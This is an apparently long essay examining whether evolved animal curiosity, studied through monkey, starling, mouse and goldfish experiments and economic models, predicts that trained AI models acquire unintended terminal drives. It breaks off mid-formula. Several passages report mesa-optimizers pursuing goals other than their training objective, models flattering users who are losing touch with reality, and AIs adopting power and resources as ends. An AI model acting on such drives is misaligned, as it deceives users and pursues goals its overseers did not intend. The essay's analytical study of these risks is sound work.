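# Does evolved curiosity predict the drives that AI models acquire in training?

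## The inference from animal curiosity to trained models

Humans and many other animals are curious: they investigate new objects, odd noises and unsolved puzzles even when nothing else they want depends on the answer. Their brains are products of natural selection, which favours a trait only for its effect on reproduction. Some writers on AI safety take this as a warning, because developers also make AI models by a process that improves a system against a measure. These writers expect that process to leave models wanting for their own sake things that were merely useful during training. Critics reply that selection and training work too differently for one to predict the results of the other.

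### Selection and training

Natural selection acts wherever organisms differ, inherit their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants. Over generations, traits that lead to more descendants become more common. Biologists call this measure of success inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, including copies passed on by relatives it has helped. Fitness is an outer criterion, meaning what an optimising process selects or trains for. It is called "outer" because it need not appear anywhere inside the organism or model that the process produces.

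Taste buds show that what an animal wants can differ greatly from the reason the want evolved. According to *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, a liking for sugar and fat spread because ancestors who had it found the scarcest and most critical foods. The taste bud itself is only a molecular sensor, connected to circuitry that makes the eater want more of the same food. Neither the sensor nor the circuitry refers to descendants. The sensor responds to ice cream just as it did to fruit, although surplus calories now do harm. The essay takes its title from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited and do not try to maximise fitness.

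Gradient descent is the corresponding process in AI. A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Current models have billions or trillions of them. A training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes its error, or loss, as a single number. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Repeating this step many times can turn a random network into a capable one, though no engineer chooses the individual parameter values.

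Developers usually train language models in two stages, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats this as the standard approach. In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of a text. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* describes a network early in this stage as having something closer to reflexes than to goals. Given the words "Pleased to meet", it outputs "you". In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and people or software score the attempts. The score is the reward, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model's way of choosing actions in each situation its policy.

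The word "reward" is misleading to newcomers. It refers to a number computed by the training software, which the model need not enjoy or aim at. After training ends, the software stops computing loss and reward, and the network acts on the parameters that training produced. Similarly, an animal acts on what it inherited from ancestors that reproduced successfully, and it need not aim at reproduction.

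### Means, ends and the three senses of curiosity

Whether a model "wants" something as an end depends on whether that thing is a terminal goal or an instrumental one, pursued only because it helps to get something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of someone who wants chocolate, so they pocket their car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, they put the keys back but still want chocolate, because getting the keys was an instrumental goal and chocolate was the terminal one.

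Yudkowsky also gives the distinction a mathematical form. Let U(O) be how much an agent values an outcome O, and P(O|A) the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action A. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(A) = Σ P(O|A) × U(O),

summed over all outcomes. Terminal values are in U. Instrumental values arise from P, from beliefs about what leads to what, so they change whenever those beliefs change. The news of the earthquake altered P and left U alone.

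Real brains and networks may not have two such neatly separated functions, so a looser term suits them better. A terminal drive is a tendency to pursue something for its own sake, which persists when the pursuit no longer serves anything else. It need not be conscious or overriding. A person can like chocolate for itself and still skip it to catch a train. Terminal drives are hard to detect because they are identified by this persistence. As long as keys reliably lead to chocolate, a person who loves keys and a person who loves chocolate will both pick up the keys. An observer can tell the two people apart only when the keys no longer lead to chocolate.

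An agent can want information as a means to other goals or for its own sake. The instrumental worth of information is called the value of information, and it is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. Phoning the supermarket before setting out has this kind of value if the answer might change the plan. A curiosity drive is a terminal drive to gain information, so it would keep an agent investigating even where the expected gain is zero.

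In everyday use, "curiosity" has three senses that people rarely separate, and this confuses arguments about AI. Nate Soares distinguishes them in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023). The first is a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until an explanation turns up. The second is the evolved drive through which selection produced those behaviours in humans. The third is curiosity as something people care about for its own sake. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, but Soares argues that this doesn't mean it will care about curiosity as people do, and he suspects that it won't.

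Soares makes a parallel argument about survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to avoid being hit by a truck, but it can do this by working out that it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were destroyed. Fear of death is only one way to produce this behaviour. Soares accepts that an AI might develop something like a drive, but he objects to inferring the drive from the need for the behaviour.

Humans usually value the ends their evolved drives push them toward, but not always. A person may feel an urge to read someone else's letters and think the urge worthless. That urge is enough to count as a terminal drive. A trained network has no genes, so the nearest counterpart of Soares's evolved drive is a tendency that training has installed and that operates whether or not the information will be useful. This tendency is what a comparison with evolution could predict.

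### How the comparison entered AI safety

Yudkowsky set out the evolutionary half of the inference in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He wrote that selection had a single criterion but produced "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for sugar, sex, status, music, and learning "for the love of learning". He argued that early brains could not grasp that eating now would mean offspring next summer, so selection favored brains that rewarded immediate events correlated with reproduction. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things their brains already rewarded. The essay is about people and makes no forecast about neural networks.

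Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the link to machine learning explicit in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked what happens when training produces a network that itself searches for good plans. Such a network, which they call a mesa-optimizer, ranks plans by a standard (the "mesa-objective") that can differ from the criterion used to train it (the "base objective"). They used evolution as an illustration. Selection produced human brains that pursue aims of their own, and some people decide not to have children. In a footnote, they warn that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, as an existence proof.

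The two halves of that footnote are not equally well supported. Humans are enough to prove that an optimising process can produce a mind whose goals differ from the criterion that shaped it. As a single case, though, they are weak evidence about how often this happens and even weaker evidence about which goals to expect.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy example from machine learning. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for red things scores as well as one that heads for doors, and the two behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. Redness merely accompanies success in this example, whereas having information helps to bring it about. An argument from curiosity has to concern useful means such as information, so a finding that networks learn to pursue accidental correlates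 of reward would not settle it.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the forecast most directly in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that squirrels evolved a compulsion to hoard nuts because their ancestors had to get through winters before any of them could plan. Selection could find a compulsion far more easily than the ability to store nuts as part of a plan to survive and breed. They think gradient descent likewise tends to take the easiest mechanism that brings an immediate improvement, even if that builds in an unintended drive. Their example is flattery. Training often reinforced models for flattering users, and some models kept doing so when a user was losing touch with reality. This behavior fits a drive to flatter, but it fits equally well with a model that flatters to win the user's approval,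 and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress that the training data leave the target ambiguous.

### The argument in premises

Applied to curiosity, the inference runs as follows:

1. Selection for fitness gave animals a terminal drive for information.
2. It did so because information is useful across many environments.
3. Training resembles selection in the respects that matter.
4. So training will turn some useful means into ends.

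In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge often proves useful in ways nobody can foresee, so creatures that took no delight in learning would have missed much of that knowledge. This usefulness explains why animals seek information but not why they have a drive to do so, since an animal that could estimate the value of information would seek it too. The second premise therefore also needs something like the squirrel story, in which selection could find a drive more easily than a calculation.

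Given that addition, training resembles evolution in "the respects that matter" only if it shares whatever made the drive the easier solution in animals. It is not enough that both processes are blind and improve something step by step. If animals got drives because their ancestors could not plan, a model that learns to plan early might not need them. If the reason was instead that a genome can hold only so much information, the comparison depends on whether a model's parameters face a similar limit.

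The argument from curiosity is easy to confuse with a simpler argument from evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, sets out the simpler one: evolution is like a loss function, humans do not want to minimise that loss, and so AIs will not want to minimise theirs. The essay objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. The four premises of the argument from curiosity do not require evolution to have goals, only a criterion by which some variants spread and others vanish. More importantly, the argument from curiosity goes beyond what models will not want and predicts where their wants will come from, which is a bolder claim and needs more evidence.

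The bolder claim has a narrow version, that models will acquire a curiosity drive, and a broad version, that models will acquire some terminal drives, not necessarily curiosity, from things that were useful in training. A model that hoards computing resources after they have stopped serving any purpose would support the broad version but not the narrow one. A model might also be curious because its developers added a reward for novelty or because it imitates curious people. This would fit the narrow version without supporting the broad one, because the curiosity would not have started as a useful means and become an end in the way the premises describe.

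Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI models to acquire unintended drives of some kind, but doubt that curiosity will be among them. They argue that a capable mind can get the same results by calculation. They accept, however, that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values "just like humans did".

In *AI Goals Forecast*, written as background to the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) treats the broad conclusion as one hypothesis among several. On this hypothesis, a model ends up with goals that went along with reward in training. These may include instrumentally convergent goals such as knowledge, power and resources, which help with almost any aim. Kokotajlo cites AI experiments and human evolution and learning as support. He also notes that the goals developers intend would have earned high reward too, so it is unclear why training should settle on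 a substitute. The scenario depicts AIs that adopt convergent goals as ends in themselves, but its writers did not think this outcome likely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### Who disputes it

Most of the criticism concerns the third premise. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, doubts that a blind search will do the main design work in building advanced AI. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a related argument that uses human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI capabilities. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding instead. Breeders chose the conditions under which dogs would thrive, much as developers choose training texts and rewards, and most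 breeds rarely attack people unprompted. On this view, the results of an optimising process depend heavily on how carefully someone arranged it.

*The Standard Analogy* (2024) parodies the argument in a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia, who complains of having heard the same analogy for fifteen years. Doomimir argues that human evolution is the only known example of an outer process producing a general intelligence. Simplicia replies that evolution selected only for gene copies and left everything else open, while developers can give as much detailed feedback as they like, which leaves much less room for unintended drives. The reply is good where the feedback is detailed, but weaker where a model receives a single score at the end of a long task.

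In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that natural selection had to work through a small genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, and that selection favours simple solutions much more sharply. They use this to argue that AIs will not acquire human friendship or honesty, which they regard as simple solutions that selection found because it could not encode anything more elaborate. The same reasoning weakens the argument from curiosity if a drive to know was also a simple solution, because gradient descent is then under less pressure to find it.

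## What kind of drive evolution installed

Animals usually benefit from investigating things, which makes it hard to tell why they do it. A rat that explores a new tunnel may have wanted to know what was there, or it may have been looking for food. To test whether selection gave animals a terminal drive for information, meaning a desire for information for its own sake, experimenters offer an animal early news about a reward it cannot affect, so the news has no practical value. An animal that gives up food or water for this news is not maximizing its expected reward.

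In a University of Rochester press release, Benjamin Hayden, a neuroscientist who helped run one of these experiments, compared the choice to buying a lottery ticket. A buyer can get a scratch ticket and learn the result at once, or get a ticket for a drawing held after the evening news. Any winnings arrive at the same time either way.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two rhesus macaques choose whether to find out early how large a reward would be. On each trial, the monkey chose one of two coloured targets on a screen by moving its eyes to it. A little over two seconds later it received either a large drink of about a millilitre or a tiny one of 0.04 millilitres, with both equally likely whatever it chose. One colour brought up a symbol that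 revealed the coming amount, while the other brought up an uninformative symbol. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other chose it almost always.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also tested whether the monkeys wanted the information to help them prepare for the water, such as by readying their mouths for a big drink. In a second version of the experiment, an informative symbol appeared on every trial 1.5 seconds before the water, so the monkeys always had time to prepare. Their choice affected only whether they found out even earlier, and they still chose to do so. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

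Subjects in that experiment gave up no reward to get the information. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, measured how much water monkeys would give up for it. The monkeys chose between video gambles in which coloured columns showed how much water was at stake. According to the University of Rochester, they picked the gamble with an immediate result even when its prize was up to 25% smaller. They were also keener to learn the result early when more water was at stake.

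Starlings gave up far more for advance information. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, trained six captive birds to peck at two keys. The informative key led to food on 20% of trials, and as soon as the bird pecked it, the key turned one colour if food was coming and another if it was not. The uninformative key led to food on 50% of trials, but its colours did not predict whether food was coming. The bird then waited ten seconds, whichever key it had pecked. By the end of training the starlings chose the informative key 99.9% of the time, so they missed 60% of the food they could have had.

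Vasconcelos and colleagues then lowered the informative key's chance of food further. The birds still preferred it at 15% and at 10%. At 5% they chose it about three-quarters of the time on average, but they varied so much that the result did not differ significantly from chance. Confusion about the colours does not explain these choices. When the birds could choose between the colours directly, they chose the one that meant certain food over one that meant a 50% chance on more than 80% of trials, and they rarely chose the one that meant no food.

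The newest results come from mice. Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, let thirsty mice choose between two ports with the same 25% chance of water after a ten-second wait. Odours at one port revealed the outcome, and the mice chose that port on 68% of trials. Thau (2026), in *Wouldn’t you like to know?*, gives the figure from the study's final version, which appeared in July 2026, as 78%. The mice would give up about 4 to 6 microlitres of water for this information, more than half of what they could expect to receive. Their preference shrank as the experimenters shortened the wait and vanished at a delay of between one and four seconds.

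One complication in the mouse experiment is that the mice nearly always left the port after smelling the bad-news odour, so the news did let them spend the wait elsewhere. Bussell and colleagues found no strong link between how often a mouse left and how much it preferred information. But if nearly all the mice left nearly every time, there was so little variation that a link would be hard to detect.

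### The case for an inborn reward

A monkey has to learn which coloured target brings information, just as it has to learn which lever brings juice. Researchers disagree about what drives the learning about targets. A monkey can learn to press a lever for juice because its reward circuitry, the inborn brain systems that produce the signals an animal learns from during its life, responds to sugar without any training. On the inborn view, this circuitry responds to information in much the same way.

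Some of the support comes from dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from 47 of them. The cells typically fired more when a monkey saw a target that led to an informative symbol and less when it saw one that led to a meaningless symbol, much as they do for good and bad news about water. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger in sessions when the preference was stronger.

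Other brain regions represent information and water separately. Blanchard and colleagues found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in weighing options, encoded the two independently and did not add them into one overall value. In mice, about 20% of the neurons recorded in the same area behaved differently when the animal expected information, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* (2026). The two seem to be added at a later stage, which *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations* (2024) traces to the lateral habenula, an evolutionarily old structure that helps control dopamine cells and influences the animal's choice.

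These recordings show that the brain treats information as valuable, but Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their study cannot determine how information acquires its value. Dopamine neurons also fire at a symbol that monkeys have learned to associate with a big drink, so the firing does not show that monkeys are born valuing information.

Experiments on novelty come closer to isolating an inborn mechanism, because an animal has had no chance to associate food with an object it has never seen. In *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021) found that certain inhibitory neurons in the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus, are essential to a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse. Stimulating the circuit with light could even make mice prefer new objects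 to food, according to *To know or not to know?*, a review of animal curiosity by Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024). Another review, *Seeking motivation and reward*, adds that switching the pathway on or off changes how much an animal investigates something closely, but not how much it inspects things more casually.

The zona incerta also matters in monkeys. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022) let monkeys make a new object appear by looking at a familiar one. Many neurons in the zona incerta became active before the monkeys shifted their gaze, and the monkeys sought novelty less when the researchers inactivated the region. The lateral habenula and many dopamine neurons did not control this behaviour. A monkey's desire to see new objects therefore seems to depend on partly different brain circuits from its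 desire for information about water, and "curiosity" may refer to several drives.

Brain circuits can specialise through learning, so a specialised circuit doesn't prove that a drive is inborn. Literate adults, for example, have a patch of cortex that specialises in written words, although writing is far too recent for selection to have produced it. The zona incerta is a better candidate for an inborn circuit, since it has a similar function in mice and monkeys, whose lineages separated tens of millions of years ago. *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2022) also points out that mammals seek or avoid new objects before they have learned what the objects are worth. But an animal could still have learned that new things in general tend to be rewarding. Ruling this out would take experiments on very young animals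 whose experience has been controlled.

### The case for a learned value

On the rival account, information becomes attractive through within-lifetime learning, in which experience changes an animal's brain but not its genome. A symbol that regularly comes before food becomes attractive in its own right, and psychologists then call it a conditioned reinforcer. A symbol that comes before nothing may be neutral to the animal. The animal keeps choosing the informative option because it sometimes produces the attractive symbol, without any interest in knowledge itself.

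This works only under a particular condition. Let v(p) be the pull of a symbol that signals food with probability p. In an even gamble, the informative option is worth

½ v(1) + ½ v(0),

because half the time it produces the symbol for certain food and half the time the symbol for none. The uninformative option is worth v(½). If pull is proportional to probability, the two are equal and the animal has no reason to prefer either. If the bad-news symbol has no pull at all, the animal prefers the informative option only when a sure signal pulls more than twice as hard as an even-odds signal. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka concede that uneven weighting of this sort could explain what their monkeys did.

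An animal that wants information should value bad news as well as good, since both tell it what will happen. In their review, Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons do not appear to seek signals when only the bad outcome is clearly marked, and that good-news signals generally have more influence across species. This favours the idea that animals learn to value signals that predict reward, rather than valuing information itself. Rats, however, still preferred the informative option when it had no conspicuous good-news signal. So did a group of starlings that Vasconcelos and colleagues trained with an informative key that went dark before food and lit up in a particular colour before no food. By the end, the starlings chose this key 97.7% of the time. But they had at first preferred an uninformative key that gave food more often, and changed over several sessions, so the dark key may itself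 have become a good-news signal.

A later monkey experiment is harder to explain by learned association. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka used three targets. One always led to a clear symbol, one did so half the time and one never did, and the monkeys preferred them in that order. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) describes how neurons in the monkeys' lateral habenula responded differently to the same clear symbol depending on which target had come before it. The symbol signalled the same amount of water each time, so its association with water cannot explain the difference. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka concluded that the neurons were registering whether the monkey had received more or less information than it expected.

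Iigaya and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call savouring. An animal enjoys looking forward to a reward, and a pleasant surprise makes this anticipation more enjoyable. If so, the animal wants pleasant anticipation, and information is only an instrumental goal. Savouring could also explain why mice care less about news when the wait is short, though a dislike of suspense could too. Human data have not settled the matter. Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, measured electrical activity at the scalp and concluded that their results fit both savouring and valuing information for its own sake. An animal may also have several motives at once. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned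 reinforcement*, found that where monkeys looked depended on both a desire to reduce uncertainty and the attraction of good-news symbols.

Goldfish learn by association, as birds and mammals do, so they seemed a good test of whether associative learning alone produces a preference for information. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave eight goldfish a choice between informative and uninformative options that both led to food half the time. Over 30 days and more than 500 choices each, the fish developed no preference. They had learned the signals, since they stayed near the feeder when food was coming and swam away when it was not. Ajuwon and colleagues infer that associative learning is not enough to make goldfish prefer information, which raises the possibility that birds and mammals have evolved something extra.

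A follow-up test weakens that inference. The fish were indifferent between a signal for certain food and a signal for even odds, so for them v(1) was roughly equal to v(½), nowhere near twice as large. The associative account predicts no preference for news in an animal like that. Ajuwon and colleagues themselves suggest that a signal for certain food may not have been especially attractive to the fish. The experiment still shows that an animal can learn by association without preferring news.

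### The case for a misapplied rule

Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that their starlings valued information for itself. They attribute the preference to how birds hunt. A predator whose prey escapes breaks off the chase and looks for something else, so in the wild it almost never has to sit through a wait that it knows will end in nothing. Birds were therefore under no selection pressure to count such waits against an option. In the laboratory the bird does have to sit through them, but it still ignores them when it chooses.

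Suppose a bird rates each key by the food it gets per second of waiting, and ignore the time it spends searching and eating. If the informative key has a 20% chance of giving food, five pecks produce one meal on average and take 50 seconds of waiting. For 40 of those seconds, the bird already knows that no food is coming. It doesn't count them, so it rates the key at one meal per 10 seconds. The uninformative key has a 50% chance of giving food, so two pecks produce one meal on average. The bird doesn't know the outcome while it waits, so it counts all 20 seconds. It therefore rates the informative key twice as highly, even though that key gives food less often. In general, if the wait is t and the uninformative key gives food with probability p, the bird rates the informative key at 1/t and the uninformative key at p/t. The informative key's own chance of food doesn't affect either rating,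 which explains why the starlings barely reacted when the experimenters halved it.

This account also predicts that the preference disappears if the news arrives only at the end of the wait, because the bird would then count every second at both keys. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with another group of birds, which almost never chose the informative key. The result supports the rule, but a bird that dislikes suspense would have made the same choice, since news at the last moment hardly shortens it.

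The rule fits other species less well. Rats stop choosing the informative option when it means giving up a lot of reward. The original model could not explain this, though researchers have since extended it to cover differences between species. A rule about abandoning prey also has no obvious bearing on monkeys that shift their gaze to see a new object when no food is available.

### Three different precedents

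If information is an inborn reward, the first premise holds as it stands. In that case, natural selection itself turned information from a means into an end by building a liking for it into animals' reward circuitry, so selection is the process to compare with AI training.

If animals learn to value information, they set a different precedent for AI. Evolution would have given them a liking for food and water and the ability to learn, and each animal would have come to value information for its own sake during its life, after first using it as a means to those rewards. The counterpart of AI training would then be an animal's learning from reward, rather than evolution. Objections based on the small size of the genome would be much weaker, because the genome would not need to specify information as a reward. But a learned value may also be less durable than an inborn one. Animals generally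 lose interest in a signal when food stops following it, whereas a terminal drive for information would persist. The starling results don't show which kind of value the birds had. The birds abandoned the informative key once its chance of food fell to zero, but the outcome was then certain, so the key no longer provided any information.

If the birds are misapplying a foraging rule, they have not acquired a new end. They still want food but misjudge how to get it. An AI model could similarly keep gathering information long after this had stopped being useful, without valuing information for its own sake. Correcting the misjudgement would stop the behaviour, whereas a creature with a curiosity drive would continue even if it understood what it was giving up. Researchers can't test starlings for this difference by explaining the error to them.

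The three accounts may apply to different animals. The evidence for an inborn drive is strongest for novelty in mammals. For news about rewards, it is strongest in macaques, whose neurons respond to information in ways that the value of individual symbols does not explain. A learned value or a misapplied rule can explain most of the results in pigeons and starlings, so the enormous sacrifices these birds make are the weakest part of the evidence for curiosity.

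### How general the drive is

In the experiments where animals give up some reward for information, they learn only whether, or how much, food or water will arrive within about 15 seconds. People are curious about much more, such as distant galaxies. Ajuwon and colleagues propose testing whether animals also seek information about their companions or the layout of their habitat. Older experiments give some reason to expect wider interests. Monkeys have worked at mechanical puzzles for days without reward, and rats explore mazes that contain no food. More recently, macaques have shown an interest in what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

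Animals do not simply want as much information as possible, either. Human adults report the most curiosity about trivia questions when they are moderately unsure of the answer, and infants and children pay most attention to moderately complex sequences. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026) reviews these findings along with evidence that macaques attend most to moderately surprising events. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people search for money in a task with many steps. Participants kept exploring unfamiliar parts of it even when this did not help, and how strongly they were drawn to novelty depended on their optimism about finding a bigger reward.

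If the drive exists to equip animals for later problems, young animals should show a stronger preference for advance news than old ones. Ajuwon and colleagues report that researchers know virtually nothing about how this preference develops with age. They suggest studying cuttlefish, which live for only about two years, so that experimenters could follow the preference through a whole life.

Testing cuttlefish would also help show how often evolution produces a drive to seek information that has no use, which matters more for the comparison with AI. At the time of the review, researchers had run these choice tests on only a handful of vertebrate species and no invertebrates. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) raises the possibility that this kind of information seeking depends on the pallium, a part of the brain that includes the mammalian cortex and is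 much less developed in fish such as goldfish. Mammals and birds might then have inherited the preference from a common ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago. In that case, the monkeys, mice and starlings would count as a single instance of evolution producing the drive, and would be no better a guide to how often this happens than humans alone. The ancestors of cuttlefish split from those of vertebrates about 500 million years ago, so if cuttlefish also preferred information they couldn't use, the preference would probably have evolved separately and would count as a second instance.

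## Why selection would favour a drive over a calculation

If some animals want information for its own sake, the reason may be the argument's second premise, that information is useful almost everywhere. But that doesn't explain why selection favoured a drive over the ability to work out what information is worth. A small example shows what that ability involves.

### What a look is worth

A hypothetical animal can feed in one of two patches. It knows that one yields 5 units of food. The other is new, and patches like it yield 12 units with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Going to the new patch without inspecting it first yields 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 units on average, so an animal that must choose at once should go to the known patch.

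Now suppose the animal can inspect the new patch before deciding. Three times in ten it finds 12 units and stays. The other seven times it finds nothing and goes back to the known patch. On average it eats

0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1.

The value of the information is 7.1 − 5 = 2.1 units of food, so inspecting is worthwhile as long as the time, effort and danger involved are equivalent to losing less than 2.1 units.

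All of that 2.1 comes from occasions when looking changes what the animal does. If the new patch could never yield more than 4, the animal would feed at the known patch whatever it found, so looking would gain it nothing. The macaques and starlings that gave up water or food for early information were in this position.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about such choices in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. An agent must choose one of several acts, numbered j, without knowing which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if Hᵢ is true. Before choosing, the agent can make a free observation with possible results Eₖ. Good showed that

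Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

The left side is the expected utility of observing first, and the right side is that of choosing at once. An agent that observes first can pick the best act for each result instead of settling on one act for all of them. In the foraging example, good news contributes 3.6 to the left side, from feeding at the new patch, and bad news contributes 3.5, from feeding at the old one, for a total of 7.1. On the right side, the animal must choose one patch without observing, and the better one gives 5. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result.

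Free information therefore never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner, meaning one that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Philosophers have proposed exceptions, but the standard reply, as Wheeler describes it, is that learning has a hidden cost in these cases, so the information was not free.

Good's reasoner creates a puzzle for the second premise. It never refuses free information and never gives up more for other information than that information is worth, yet it has no curiosity drive. It may want only food, and it has no interest in information it can't use. Giving it a drive would only do harm. If each inspection brought an inner reward worth 1 unit of food, it would give up as much as 3.1 units for a look worth 2.1. If selection could produce ideal reasoners, the usefulness of information would be a reason for animals not to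 have a curiosity drive.

### Why selection would reward a means

Economists have asked more broadly why people want food, or anything else besides descendants, when selection favours only reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer that nobody is born with an accurate picture of how the world works. They show that an agent that fully understood causes and probabilities would leave more descendants if it wanted only descendants. Real animals lack that understanding, and selection cannot easily supply it. A mutation can easily strengthen an animal's taste for carrots slightly, and selection will then keep whichever strength works best. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be far harder.

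In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and its probability is p if the agent accepts and q if it rejects. The agent sees only noisy signals of p and q, from which it forms an estimate δ of the difference p − q. Success gives the agent a utility of 1, and accepting gives it an extra utility y, which selection can adjust. The agent accepts whenever y + δ is above zero. The value of y that produces the most successes satisfies

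E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

Whenever the agent is exactly undecided, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average. If the agent's own estimates already achieve this, the best extra utility y is zero, however valuable the option is. The extra utility corrects for an error in the agent's estimate, so its size does not reflect how much the act contributes to reproduction.

Only errors in close decisions matter, because a small change in the extra utility y cannot alter other decisions. An agent that overrates eating on average may still need extra utility for eating if it underrates eating when it is nearly undecided. The best extra utility also tends to be larger when the agent's information is worse. Samuelson and Swinkels compare two situations in which the option has the same average value. The best extra utility is 3/8 in the situation where the agent's information is worse, and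 1/8 in the other. At the extreme, people cannot go without blinking for more than a few seconds, presumably because they hardly ever have good evidence that holding off would be wise. The same paper also includes a case in which the pattern is reversed.

Their examples are mostly about food, sex and danger, but the condition also applies to inspecting something new. Selection would favour a liking for inspection if animals relying on their own estimates would inspect too little, and a dislike if they would inspect too much. This changes the second premise, because the usefulness of information is not enough to produce a drive to seek it. Animals must also underestimate how useful it is.

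An animal that calculates the value of exploring may underestimate it. When it inspects a patch, it can foresee learning about food, but it is much less likely to foresee that the path it took will be an escape route next spring, so its estimate omits that benefit. The estimate also omits unforeseen dangers, which would make exploring less worthwhile. The argument therefore predicts curiosity only where the neglected benefits outweigh the neglected risks.

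Learning from experience doesn't easily correct such errors, because an animal reproduces too rarely to learn much from births alone. If it finds nutritious food rewarding, it can learn from every meal. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) studies a bandit problem, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between options with unknown odds. With a suitable utility function, the individual can adapt quickly using a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities.

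Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, divide the information behind a choice between selection and the individual. Over many generations, selection has in effect stored the information that food improves survival, but only the individual knows where the food is today. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an individual can make the best choice that both kinds of information allow, provided its utility is the number of its offspring plus a suitable term for the action itself. Curiosity would fit this scheme if the long-run fact is that looking around tends to help and the local fact is that something just moved behind that bush. But the term in their proof is tailored in detail to the action and to the information selection has stored, and a flat liking for novelty would be much cruder.

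### Searching for the best reward

These economic models start from a given mistake and derive the reward that corrects it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead let simulated creatures learn for a lifetime under thousands of different rewards, and then looked at which reward had led to the highest fitness. They call the best one the optimal reward function. In the notation of a longer paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, it is

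r* = argmax over r in R of E_{E∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r),E⟩} [F(h)].

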